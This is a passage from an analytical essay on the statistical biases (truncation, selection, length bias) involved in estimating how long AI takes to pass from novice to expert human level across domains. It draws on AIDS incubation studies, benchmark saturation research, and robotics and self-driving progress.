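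That remedy needs a duration at which the comparison set is reasonably large, and in the four AI rows the set never has more than two members. The usual formula for the estimator's uncertainty also fails at 38 years, because it divides by M(t) − D(t), which is zero there. For the step at 49 years, it gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of crossings that were shorter. The formula is meant for large samples and should not be trusted with two domains, but the width of the interval fairly indicates how little can be learned from them.

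### Crossings longer than any window

More data would fix the collapse at 38 years. But however many finished crossings the list had, none could be longer than the longest window, which in the AI Impacts cases is 64 years, for draughts. If AI would take 80 years to cross a domain it entered in 1956, the list could not show this or how many such domains there are.

The invented list of 200 finished crossings could have come from sets of domains with very different median crossing times. It came from 100 domains in each entry year, 11% of which would take more than 66 years to cross. AI could instead have entered only 89 domains in each of those years and been on course to cross all of them within 66 years, or entered 1,000, of which 91% would take more than 66 years or never be crossed. In every case, the compiler finds 89 finished crossings from 1960, 70 from 1990 and 41 from 2010, with the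 same durations. But the median crossing time is about 18 years with 89 domains per entry year and more than 66 years with 1,000.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when different values of it would produce the same data. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, found that this problem made both the total number of infected people and the percentiles of the incubation period hard to estimate from the transfusion records. Lagakos and his co-authors claimed to estimate only the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution.

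The problem would go away if no crossing could take longer than the longest window. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for truncated data, says that the data cannot test this assumption and that support for it has to come from subject knowledge. Seaman and colleagues point out that a sample can suggest the assumption holds if it has many cases with long windows and nearly all of them finished early. Even then, a separate group might have far longer delays, as with COVID-19 patients kept alive for a long time on ventilators. Robotic grasping has progressed very slowly, so a similar group is plausible for AI.

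### How much the assumed distribution matters

Analysts usually address the problem by assuming that durations follow a particular curve, fitting it to the observed part of the distribution and extrapolating to the rest. The result then depends heavily on which curve they choose, as AIDS researchers discovered.

Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, fitted four distributions to 2,093 American transfusion cases. From each fit, they also estimated how many people had been infected by the end of March 1985, around when blood screening began, and what share of infected people would ever develop AIDS. In the table, a lower error means a better fit.

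| Assumed distribution | Mean incubation | Would ever develop AIDS | Infected by March 1985 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 years | 72% | 2,016 | 3,315 |
| Two-stage (Erlang type 2) | 19.8 years | 99% | 3,506 | 3,334 |
| Three-stage (Erlang type 3) | 10.9 years | 96% | 1,890 | 3,436 |
| Normal | 14.3 years | 100% | 8,715 | 4,250 |

The Weibull and two-stage fits differ in error by less than one percent, but one gives a mean incubation period more than twice the other. Roberts and Dangerfield explained that one cannot tell from the records whether there were many infections with long incubation or fewer with short incubation. Even with the distribution fixed, the computer search could settle on different answers depending on where it started. For the normal distribution, a different starting point changed the mean from 14.3 years to 8.0, with a somewhat worse fit.

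They looked outside the incubation data to choose between the fits. The three-stage fit implied 1,890 infections by March 1985, but 1,986 people infected by then had already been diagnosed, so the fit could not be right. The Weibull fit implied only 30 more than that, which they found unrealistic. So they leaned towards a longer mean, though they stressed that the results were preliminary and that their model might make infections fall too quickly before screening began. They also mention a study by Bacchetti and Moss that used groups of patients followed in San Francisco instead of transfusion records and suggested a mean of up to 10 or 11 years.

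The COVID-19 deaths show why a good fit is little reassurance. Seaman and colleagues fitted a gamma and a log-normal distribution in four ways each. The raw mean time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days, but the gamma fits gave estimates of the true mean ranging from 19 to 36 days. Among people who would eventually die of the disease, the estimated share still alive after 30 days ranged from 21% to 88% across the eight fits. Part of the spread came from different assumptions about how fast infections were growing, but the two types of distribution also disagreed with each other. That disagreement was much less obvious over delays of up to 31 days, the range that the data could check.

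The four AI rows produce even wilder results. As another illustration, take the three distributions from the previous section and choose the version of each that makes the observed crossing times most probable, given the windows:

- **Four stages:** the mean crossing time is about 85 years.
- **Log-normal, with the same wide spread as before:** the median is roughly 2,000 years.
- **Constant hazard:** the mean is infinite.

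The estimated mean is infinite because the finished crossings took longer than a constant hazard would produce on average. Under a constant hazard, early completions are always more common than late ones, so finished crossings should on average take less than half of their windows. The four windows average 42 years, so the crossings should average less than 21, but they average 30. Raising the assumed mean spreads completions more evenly across the windows and always improves the fit, so no finite mean fits best. The observed durations are less than twice as probable under the best of the three distributions as under the worst, so there is almost no reason to prefer one.

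An analyst can avoid choosing a curve by trying a range of values for the missing share. The *coxrt vignette* does this when it compares the incubation periods of two age groups in the transfusion data, using only people infected from 1983 onwards, whose longest window was 3.5 years. As the assumed share of incubation periods too long to observe rises from zero to 55% in one group, the estimated hazard ratio between the groups rises from 3.2 to about 7.7. The assumption therefore affects the size of the difference but not its direction, since the 95% interval excludes equal hazards at every value tried.

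For crossing times, the adjustment is a single multiplication. In the invented list, after correction, 46% of the crossings that take no more than 66 years finished within 16. If 11% of all crossings take longer than 66 years, the overall share finishing within 16 is 41%, and if half do, it is 23%. It cannot exceed 46%, because the missing crossings all take longer than 66 years. A large enough list of finished crossings can therefore set an upper limit on the share of crossings that are fast, provided that speed does not depend on the date of entry and the list omits crossings only because they were unfinished. Finding how far the true share is below that limit requires a count of the domains that AI has entered but not finished crossing.

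## What became of the domains that stalled or were abandoned?

The closest thing to such a count covers benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. The data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded the best results on each test and was the largest collection of its kind. The dataset includes tests on which scores had stopped rising and tests that hardly anyone used, both of which a list of finished crossings would omit. But the data cannot be used to measure how long AI took to pass the best humans, because the vast majority of the tests had no expert scores for comparison.

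About half of the benchmarks have almost no history. Only 1,935 of them (51%) have results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues studied the shape of progress only where there were at least five record scores over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or about one in six. Some benchmarks use several measures of performance, so these 654 produced 1,079 curves. An algorithm sorted the curves into three groups:

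- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) came close to their highest value early and then barely moved.
- 241 (22%) were flat or nearly flat at first and then jumped.

These percentages cover only benchmarks that stayed in use long enough to have a curve. A benchmark that researchers tried twice and abandoned is in none of the three groups, so the percentages do not show what share of all benchmarks stalled.

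### What a flat curve can mean

Ott and colleagues give three possible causes of a flat curve: the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the test, or systems reached the test's maximum score. If the technology stopped improving, the crossing is unfinished and may take decades more. If researchers lost interest, AI may since have passed the best humans without anyone checking. If systems reached the maximum score, the crossing may be over, provided that maximum is above the best human score.

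A faulty test can also make scores level off. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI reported that among the tasks that models often failed, many had checks that rejected correct solutions.

It is hard to tell these causes apart from the curves. Without an outside standard for a good or bad score, Ott and colleagues measured each new record against the benchmark's own history:

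relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (best result − first result).

Suppose accuracy on one test rises from 20% to 28% and then stops at 30%, while accuracy on another rises from 90% to 98% and then to 100%. In both cases, the first gain makes up 80% of the total improvement. The two histories are identical on this measure, although AI has solved the second test and still gets 70% of the first wrong.

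The definition of abandonment has a different weakness. Ott and colleagues call a benchmark *disbanded* from the year in which results stop appearing for good, but nobody can know that no more will appear. A test with results in 2019 and then none until 2023 would count as disbanded in data ending in 2022, but not in data ending in 2024. The number of disbanded benchmarks peaked in 2021, and Ott and colleagues thought this was partly because their data ended in mid-2022.

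Researchers can also abandon a test without abandoning the task. In language processing, no established task stopped producing record scores, though many individual tests did. Researchers may have moved to a newer version of the test, as with VQA, a set of questions about pictures that has a second edition. However, the chart that shows this leaves out benchmarks with results from fewer than three dates and tasks with only one recorded improvement, so it would probably miss an abandoned task.

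Many tests may have stalled because few people worked on them. Among the language datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as the rest combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from that year with 20 unpopular ones, and found that the median number of papers was 14 for the popular group and two for the unpopular one. If only two papers report results on a test, a lack of progress is weak evidence that the test is hard.

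Some apparent stalls may also be gaps in the data. Ott and colleagues checked 20 of the datasets in Papers With Code by sampling 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a record score, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that number. The estimate rests on only 14 papers, so the 95% interval for coverage is wide, from roughly a fifth to just over a half. Scores on a test whose last recorded improvement was in 2018 may therefore have improved several times since. The check covered only datasets already on the website, so it could not show how many benchmarks the website had missed entirely.

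### Saturated or stuck?

In their newer study of 60 language benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *stagnated* if the best models score too closely to tell apart, and *saturated* if those models are also near the test's ceiling. This distinction would be useful for crossing times. A benchmark that has stagnated without saturating may still leave a better model much room to improve.

In practice, their measure hardly separates the two. They seldom had a reliable estimate of a test's ceiling, so they used the highest score any model had achieved. The best model is then at the ceiling by definition. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

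index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

The index ranges from 0 to 1, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated from 0.7 and very highly saturated from 0.9. The formula doesn't require high scores. For example, if two tests have 10,000 questions each, and the top five models score between 30% and 31% on the first and between 97% and 98% on the second, the default settings give an index of about 0.98 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The test that models mostly fail counts as more saturated because scores near 30% have a larger standard error, so a one-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference.

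Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation. The 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 of them in the top category, could therefore include tests on which AI has stalled as well as tests it has mastered. Neither this study nor the one by Ott and colleagues measures how long AI took to reach human level.

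The selection rules also removed most abandoned benchmarks before the analysis began. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks mentioned in developers' documents, but excluded any that appeared in fewer than five of them. Benchmarks from any source also needed current scores for several models, which excluded BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 smaller tests.

Suppose developers adopt 100 benchmarks. Models saturate 40 and are still improving on another 40, and developers drop the remaining 20 after three reports because nobody is making progress. A rule that requires at least five reports keeps the first 80 and removes all 20 that stalled, which raises the saturated share from 40% to 50%.

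This selection makes sense for a study of tests that developers still use. But it would be a poor basis for estimating how often AI fails to finish a crossing, because developers stop reporting some tests when AI keeps failing them.

### Robots and household work

Robotic manipulation is the clearest case of a slow domain that the lists of crossings left out. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined it much more closely than AI Impacts had. They chose concrete tasks and assessed the best available robot on each, whether or not it succeeded. Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects.

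| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse |
| Works fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
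| Only fragments demonstrated | Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture |

Only one of the eleven was in full commercial use, in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan picks items at close to human speed and needs help with the few it cannot handle. In homes, robots were typically two to ten times slower than people. One company reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was getting robots to work with new objects and in new places, which few demonstrations had tested.

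This list is close to what is needed to study crossing times, because most of its entries are unfinished. But Rivière and Denain included only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to assess, so a task that nobody had attempted, or that companies had tried and quietly dropped, would not appear.

Splitting a domain can bring back the original bias. Suppose robots pass the best human warehouse pickers in 2028 and a compiler adds "warehouse picking" to a list of crossings. The list gains one finished case from robotics but still omits cooking and kitchen cleaning. If the compiler had treated manipulation as a single domain, that domain would still be unfinished.

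Benchmark scores for robots vary just as widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but says that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. The second figure also comes from a simulation. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for the BEHAVIOR household benchmark shows that the winning team of 2025 completed 12.4% of tasks in full, in a competition that used 50 simulated tasks. Since both scores come from simulations, the gap between them probably has more to do with the length of the BEHAVIOR tasks, which combine planning and control across a whole house. The next competition has 100 tasks, and Stanford plans to announce the winners on 4 November 2026.

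More recent reports suggest that robots are improving steadily but have not finished crossing the human range. According to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, the French company Gobano claims that its robot folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. It handled only 68% as many towels per hour as a human worker. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes rapid progress but large remaining obstacles, because building a robot that repeats a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than building one that does it once.

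If AI Impacts was right that robots had entered the human range on some tasks by January 2015, then by late 2026 they had been crossing it for more than eleven years and had not finished. The true time could be much longer, since Ellis could not find a date when robots reached beginner level.

### Self-driving cars

By 2017, Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. Later evidence suggests that progress was slow but had not stopped, though this varies by company.

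METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares progress in driving with progress in several other fields. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. For driving, METR took reports of how far Tesla cars travelled before a person had to take over, converted the distances into times, and assumed a constant rate of failure. If failures come every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to one half at t = k × ln 2, so the time horizon is about 0.69k minutes.

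On this measure, Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years in driving and between seven and 20 months in the faster fields. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, so progress in driving was slow but had not stopped.

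The estimate may reflect Tesla's system more than self-driving in general. METR thought Waymo, a rival company, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for a comparison. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, the year Alexander thought progress had stalled, but METR was unsure how to interpret the claim. Drivers may also have used Tesla's system mainly in conditions they knew it could handle, which would make it look more reliable than it was.

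Driving was also the only domain in METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark. METR suspected that people may create benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster than it is across all tasks. The slow progress in driving fits that suspicion, but a single case is weak evidence.

By late 2025, self-driving was a large commercial service. Stanford HAI reports about 450,000 Waymo trips a week in American cities and about 11 million fully driverless rides over the year by Apollo Go, a Chinese service. Both mostly run in areas with good weather, and people can take over remotely when necessary. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed.

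Whether AI has finished crossing the human range in driving depends on how the domain and the human standard are defined. Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, using data up to September 2025. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the human figure was 198 and Waymo's was 8. Waymo produced this comparison itself, and it covers only the places where Waymo operates and concerns drivers in general rather than the best ones. Someone who defines the domain as carrying passengers safely in those cities might say that AI has passed the average driver, but the crossing would be unfinished if the standard is the best human driver on any road and in any weather.

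One company's failure also need not mean the domain has failed. General Motors discontinued its self-driving service, Cruise, in December 2024. Anyone who followed only Cruise would have recorded AI's crossing of the human range in driving as abandoned, even though Waymo's trips in California rose sharply in 2025.

### Why a stall can end

The 241 curves that stayed flat before jumping are the best evidence that a stall doesn't have to be permanent. If Ott and colleagues had stopped collecting data just before each jump, they would have seen only the flat part. Some of the 378 curves that were still flat when the data ended may have jumped since.

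Judgements about difficult tests can quickly go out of date. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a benchmark that had remained unsaturated despite prolonged exposure. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1.

Computer use, where AI systems operate ordinary programs through the screen, followed a similar pattern. METR found in 2025 that AI systems' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter there than in software and reasoning, and did not know whether such weak domains would catch up or stagnate. Stanford HAI later reported that accuracy on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance.

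Sudden progress often comes from outside the domain. Ott and colleagues note that researchers adapted methods from image recognition to classify text, and later adapted language methods to images. Robotics may be changing in a similar way. Every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks in Rivière and Denain's study now starts from a model trained on broad data instead of building a separate model for each task. When the Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real-world trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialised models on nearly all tasks. Years of failure with specialised robots may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a general model will succeed.

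The same dependence makes many domains likely to stall or revive together. An analyst who treats 50 stalled language tests as 50 independent pieces of evidence will be too confident, because one new method could restart progress on most of them at once.

A stalled domain should stay in the dataset as an unfinished crossing, with the date of the last check. Suppose AI has crossed the human range in five of ten domains and stalled in the other five after 20 years. Dropping the stalled domains makes it look as if AI always finishes crossing. Counting them as permanent failures implies that AI will never cross the range in half of all domains, which nobody has shown. Recording them as "more than 20 years" avoids both assumptions.

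Abandonment is harder to handle, because there may be no later check to record. If researchers stop using a test in 2019, a language model built for other purposes might become able to beat the best human score in 2024, but the dataset would not show that the crossing was over because nobody ran the test. Statisticians call this *loss to follow-up* and treat the crossing as right-censored at the last check. Abandonment would be a *competing event* only if it stopped AI from ever finishing the crossing.

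### How the records disappear

Leaderboards are poor records of failure, even while someone maintains them, because a team that spends two years failing to beat the best score may have nothing to publish. Ott and colleagues note that scientific rewards depend heavily on setting records. Their yearly chart also groups together benchmarks with no new results and benchmarks where new results failed to beat the record, so a reader cannot tell whether researchers kept trying or stopped.

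The loss of Papers With Code made this worse. Meta, which owned the website, shut it down in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026). The leaderboards are gone, and the address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. CodeSOTA's *What happened to Papers with Code?* puts the closure at about 24 or 25 July, based on users' accounts. CodeSOTA wants to replace the site, so it has a reason to stress what was lost, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025.

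The old data remain publicly available, according to CodeSOTA and Coursera, and Ott and colleagues deposited their own edited version in an online archive. A researcher could use these files to look for tests that stalled before 2025, but would struggle to find out what happened to those tests afterwards, because nobody is adding results to the files. For the same reason, the definition of a disbanded benchmark would now cover every test in them, including those on which researchers are still setting records.

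Even less information may be recoverable about work that never had a leaderboard. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* mentions "a dozen false starts" in household humanoid robots since the 1960s without listing them. To include these attempts in a study of crossing times, a researcher would need to know what each robot could do and when its makers gave up.

In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes starting to rebuild the website, using AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards. So far the project covers only high-impact papers already known to contain leading results. Those papers are unlikely to include a test on which progress stopped in 2018, so the new leaderboards will probably start without it.

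## How do fame, tractability and good records decide which domains are studied?

A domain usually gets onto a list of crossing times only if people thought it mattered, researchers found it workable, and someone kept usable scores. These conditions would bias the average crossing time even if AI had already crossed the human range in every domain, so they are a separate problem from truncation. They don't all bias it in the same direction.

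AI Impacts left Texas hold'em, arithmetic and constraint satisfaction out of its older survey because, it said, it had not investigated them well enough. Constraint satisfaction covers problems such as timetabling exams so that no student has two at once. Grace had named arithmetic as an obvious example of a quick crossing, so at least one of the missing domains was probably fast. Four of the five dated crossings in AI Impacts' later index are in games.

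### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to explain why he was using an expensive computer at a Soviet physics institute to play correspondence chess. He replied that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence, referring to the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) asks why researchers chose chess when draughts, Go and Nim also had clear rules. He concludes that the culture that had grown up around chess mattered more than its rules.

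People in the West had long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. From 1770, the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess machine with a person hidden inside, toured Europe for 84 years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Go was at least as old, but few people outside Asia played it. The Computer History Museum says the founders of AI saw logic as the basis of intelligence and valued it above bodily and social skills. This preference may be one reason the lists have so many board games and so little about robots.

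Chess also suited the computers of the time. In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, and he wrote that the problem was "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution". His method, minimax, looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Faster computers could look further ahead, so chess programs improved with every generation of hardware and won more tournaments each year. Ensmenger thinks this visible progress was valuable in a field that usually fell short of its predictions.

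Finally, chess players kept unusually good records. They wrote down games in a standard notation, in which Be5 means a bishop moves to e5, so programmers had a large archive that was easy to enter into a machine. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, proposed chess as a general gauge of how far AI still had to go. It noted that tournament players had had numerical ratings for 40 years and that the same scale worked for machines.

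Even in chess, the early record is poor. Ensmenger dates the first working chess program to 1957. Alan Turing had written one earlier, but only on paper, because no machine could run it. If Ensmenger is right, the alternative start date of about 1950 cannot be based on the results of a working program, and AI Impacts was probably right to prefer 1957.

### Which way the average moves

Choosing workable problems usually makes the average crossing look shorter. Shannon's rule excludes both trivial and hopeless domains. Suppose again that crossings have a constant hazard and a true mean of 30 years, and that researchers ignore the 15% that would take less than five years because they seem trivial and the 14% that would take more than 60 because they seem too hard. The average of the rest is 24.5 years. Excluding the slow crossings changes the average more because they can exceed the mean by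 any amount, while a quick crossing can be at most 30 years below it.

METR suspected that people create benchmarks where they expect progress soon. If they wait until a method has started to work, they will tend to choose domains that are about to progress quickly. But clear rules alone don't guarantee a quick crossing, since chess took half a century.

Fame can make the average crossing time look longer than it is. Chess programs spent decades losing to good players, which gave people time to organise contests and follow the results. A two-year crossing may be over before anyone thinks of holding a contest, or it may fall between two measurements. If researchers compare AI with people every five years, they have only a 40% chance of doing so during a two-year crossing.

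Five-year gaps between tests hardly matter when crossings are long. If the hazard is constant and the true mean is 30 years, a list that omits every crossing falling between two tests would have a mean of 32 years. If the true mean is five years, the list's mean would be about seven. ImageNet's three-year crossing is visible largely because researchers held the contest annually.

Fame also attracts effort, which can shorten a crossing. Kronrod used the prestige of chess to justify his computer time, and a less prestigious game might have got none. So chess may have been a slow domain that would have been even slower without its fame. Predictions for neglected domains that are based on famous ones may therefore underestimate how long a crossing will take.

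Poor records can distort the figures in either direction. Dating the start of a crossing requires a comparison between machines and beginners. Developers often have no reason to make one, because beating a novice, unlike beating a champion, doesn't make the news. In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Ellis found that developers had tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. The lack of comparisons with ordinary players was one reason Ellis moved from measuring durations to describing how humans and machines differ.

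If a dataset dates the start of a crossing from the first documented level of AI performance, it will underestimate how long the crossing took, as Ellis's figure of 18 years for poker probably does. But requiring a good rating scale may favour domains with long crossings. Ratings exist mainly where people compete, and competition produces champions who have trained for most of their lives. Few people spend years learning to label photographs, so AI needs to improve less to beat the best of them.

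### Crossings caught in progress

Long crossings are more likely to be noticed than short ones. As a simple case, suppose AI enters new domains at a steady rate, and a journalist picks a random date and lists every crossing under way on that date. A 50-year crossing is under way on five times as many dates as a 10-year one, so it is five times as likely to be on the list. Statisticians call this *length-biased sampling*.

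If half of all crossings take 10 years and half take 50, the true mean is 30 years. But five-sixths of the crossings on the journalist's list took 50 years, so the list's mean is 43.3 years.

For a general formula, let m be the true mean and s the standard deviation. The chance of being listed is proportional to the crossing time T, so the mean of the listed crossings is E[T²]/E[T]. Since E[T²] = m² + s²,

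mean of crossings caught in progress = m(1 + CV²), where CV = s/m.

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation s divided by the mean. In the example s is 20 years, so CV is two-thirds and the formula gives an apparent mean of 30 × (1 + 4/9) = 43.3 years. If the hazard is constant, CV is 1 and a true mean of 30 years appears as 60. In that case about 28% of all crossings take less than ten years, compared with only about 4% of those on the journalist's list.

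The next table applies the formula to the three invented distributions from earlier, all with a true mean of 30 years. The formula assumes that AI has always been entering domains, but the last column assumes that it started 70 years ago, roughly when the first programs played draughts and chess.

| Spread of crossing times | CV | Mean if caught in progress | The same, with entries from the past 70 years only |
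|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 0.5 | 37.5 years | 37 years |
| Constant hazard | 1 | 60 years | 52 years |
| Log-normal | 2.9 | 285 years | 82 years |

The journalist would have to wait for every crossing to finish before calculating these means. A compiler who publishes sooner also has to deal with truncation. Suppose the hazard is constant and the compiler picks the crossings under way in 1990 in domains AI has entered since 1956, then in 2020 lists those that have finished. Their mean is 26 years, close to the true 30 because the two errors nearly cancel. If the compiler had closed the list in 2000, the mean would have been 19.

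Chess, draughts and Go were well-known contests long before AI won them, so the AI Impacts cases probably have some length bias. But nobody picked these cases by choosing a random date, so the formula cannot give the size of the bias.

### Weighting the domains on a list

If compilers know how likely each kind of domain was to get onto their list, they can correct the average by weighting. Suppose AI has crossed the human range in 100 domains, 10 famous and 90 obscure.

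| Group | Domains that exist | Domains listed | Mean crossing time | Weight per listed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 8 | 40 years | 1.25 |
| Obscure | 90 | 9 | 15 years | 10 |

The raw mean of the 17 listed domains is (8 × 40 + 9 × 15)/17 = 26.8 years. To correct it, divide the number of domains in each group by the number listed, so that each famous domain stands for 1.25 domains and each obscure one stands for 10. The weighted mean is

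(8 × 1.25 × 40 + 9 × 10 × 15)/100 = 17.5 years.

Weighting the domains this way makes the result less precise, because nine of the 17 supply 90% of the weight. By a standard formula, the 17 weighted domains carry about as much information as 11 unweighted ones. If AI had taken 60 years instead of 15 to cross the human range in one of the obscure domains, the weighted mean would be 4.5 years higher, compared with 2.6 for the raw mean.

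The correction also assumes that the listed domains resemble the unlisted ones in the same group. That would be wrong if compilers usually heard of an obscure domain because AI had crossed it quickly. Suppose the 81 unlisted obscure domains took 32 years on average. The true mean of all 100 would then be about 31 years, and the weighted figure of 17.5 would be less accurate than the raw 26.8.

If a list has only length bias, each crossing needs a weight of 1/T instead, where T is the crossing time. The weighted average is then the harmonic mean, which is the number of crossings divided by the sum of 1/T. In the earlier example, the journalist catches one 10-year crossing for every five 50-year ones, so the harmonic mean is 6/(1/10 + 5/50) = 30 years, the correct mean.

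As an illustration, applying the same weights to the six AI Impacts durations, with retinopathy at 20 years, reduces the mean from 26.7 years to 11.7. Most of that fall comes from ImageNet, which took three years to cross the range and has different endpoints from chess. Without ImageNet, the mean falls only from 31.4 years to 27.8. The weights also assume that a domain's chance of being listed was proportional to its crossing time, and there is no evidence for this.

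Weighting cannot correct for domains that had no chance of being listed. Suppose there are another 50 domains, such as calming an angry customer, in which nobody has ever scored people and machines on the same scale. Their chance of being listed is zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero. The compiler's list would be the same whether their mean crossing time was five years, which would make the mean for all 150 domains about 13 years, or 100 years, which would make it about 45.

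Ellis faced a version of this problem in a project that used five tasks to represent different aspects of human cognition. Ellis chose text summarisation partly as a proxy for other language tasks, but later realised that those tasks can involve difficulties, such as sarcasm and colloquialisms, that summarisation need not. Giving summarisation more weight would not have shown how well AI handled them.

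### How technology forecasters handle selected histories

Researchers who forecast the cost of technologies also depend on whatever records survive. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers 66 technologies, chosen mainly because their cost histories were available. Many of the cost histories for chemicals stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

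Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies that had shown no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear power, whose costs had generally risen by a factor of two or three. Dropping them made sense because the aim was to measure forecast errors for improving technologies. But the remaining 53 would give too high an estimate of how fast technologies improve in general, because Farmer and Lafond selected them for having improved. A list of only the domains where AI has finished crossing the human range is biased in the same way.

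To check whether their results depended on the selection, they removed a random half of the 53 technologies and reran the analysis, repeating this 10,000 times. The forecast errors still grew with time in the same way, which is good evidence that a handful of technologies did not produce the result. The check cannot show the effect of the 13 technologies they had dropped, or of those nobody had recorded, because every random half comes from the same 53. Resampling the six AI Impacts cases would have a similar limit, because any three of them include at least one game.

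*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses 51 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. It notes that the database comes from published curves and is not a representative sample, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. It leaves out DNA sequencing, which had the fastest fall in cost of all 53, because no production data were available.

### Choosing the domains before looking at the results

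A better method is to settle on a full list of domains, called a *sampling frame*, before finding out how AI has done in them. The researcher draws domains from the list at random, then looks up when AI entered and finished crossing the human range in each one. Domains where AI has not finished crossing stay in the sample. Every domain on the list has a known chance of selection, however famous it is.

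Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, built a frame of this kind from about five million US patents, each classified under two official systems. They paired every class in one system with every class in the other and counted the patents in both. For example, 20,575 patents fell under internal-combustion engines in both systems. Only two fell under both image projectors and electrical switchboards, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance, so they discarded that pair. After assigning each patent to a single pair and dropping pairs with fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 domains covering 97% of the patents.

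Because the frame is nearly complete, it shows how little anyone has measured. Researchers had reliable improvement rates for just over 30 domains, which held less than 15% of the patents. Singh and colleagues used a formula fitted to 30 measured technologies to predict the rate for each of the 1,757 domains from how central its patents were in the citation network. The predictions run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network management. The fastest domains are mostly software, where people have rarely measured performance over time, so the highest predictions are among the hardest to check. Predicting crossing times from some trait of each domain would have the same weakness, since the formula would have to come from the few domains with good records.

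Video games would make a better sampling frame for crossing times than patents, because most patents don't describe tasks on which a machine could be compared with a person. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a platform for testing AI on Atari 2600 games. Its developers started from the 381 games on a Wikipedia list. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode, were neither adult-themed nor prototypes, and ran on the platform. From these they drew 50 at random for the final test, and tuned their programs on a separate set of five.

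The games were chosen without regard to AI's results on them, but fame affected the choice because a game needed its own Wikipedia page. The sample therefore cannot represent the 258 excluded games. The human scores are also too limited to show when AI crossed the whole human range. They are averages over five attempts at each of a selection of games by someone who had never played Atari games, so they provide a bottom for the range but no top.

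Even a fixed set of games doesn't guarantee comparable dates. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers' evaluation methods had become very diverse over time. Two groups could therefore date the same crossing to different years. The games are also far from independent, because researchers aim to build agents that can play dozens of them.

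The benchmarks from Papers With Code cover a much wider range of tasks, though most lack expert scores. But people create benchmarks only for tasks they think are worth testing, so fame and tractability have already influenced which tasks are available to sample.

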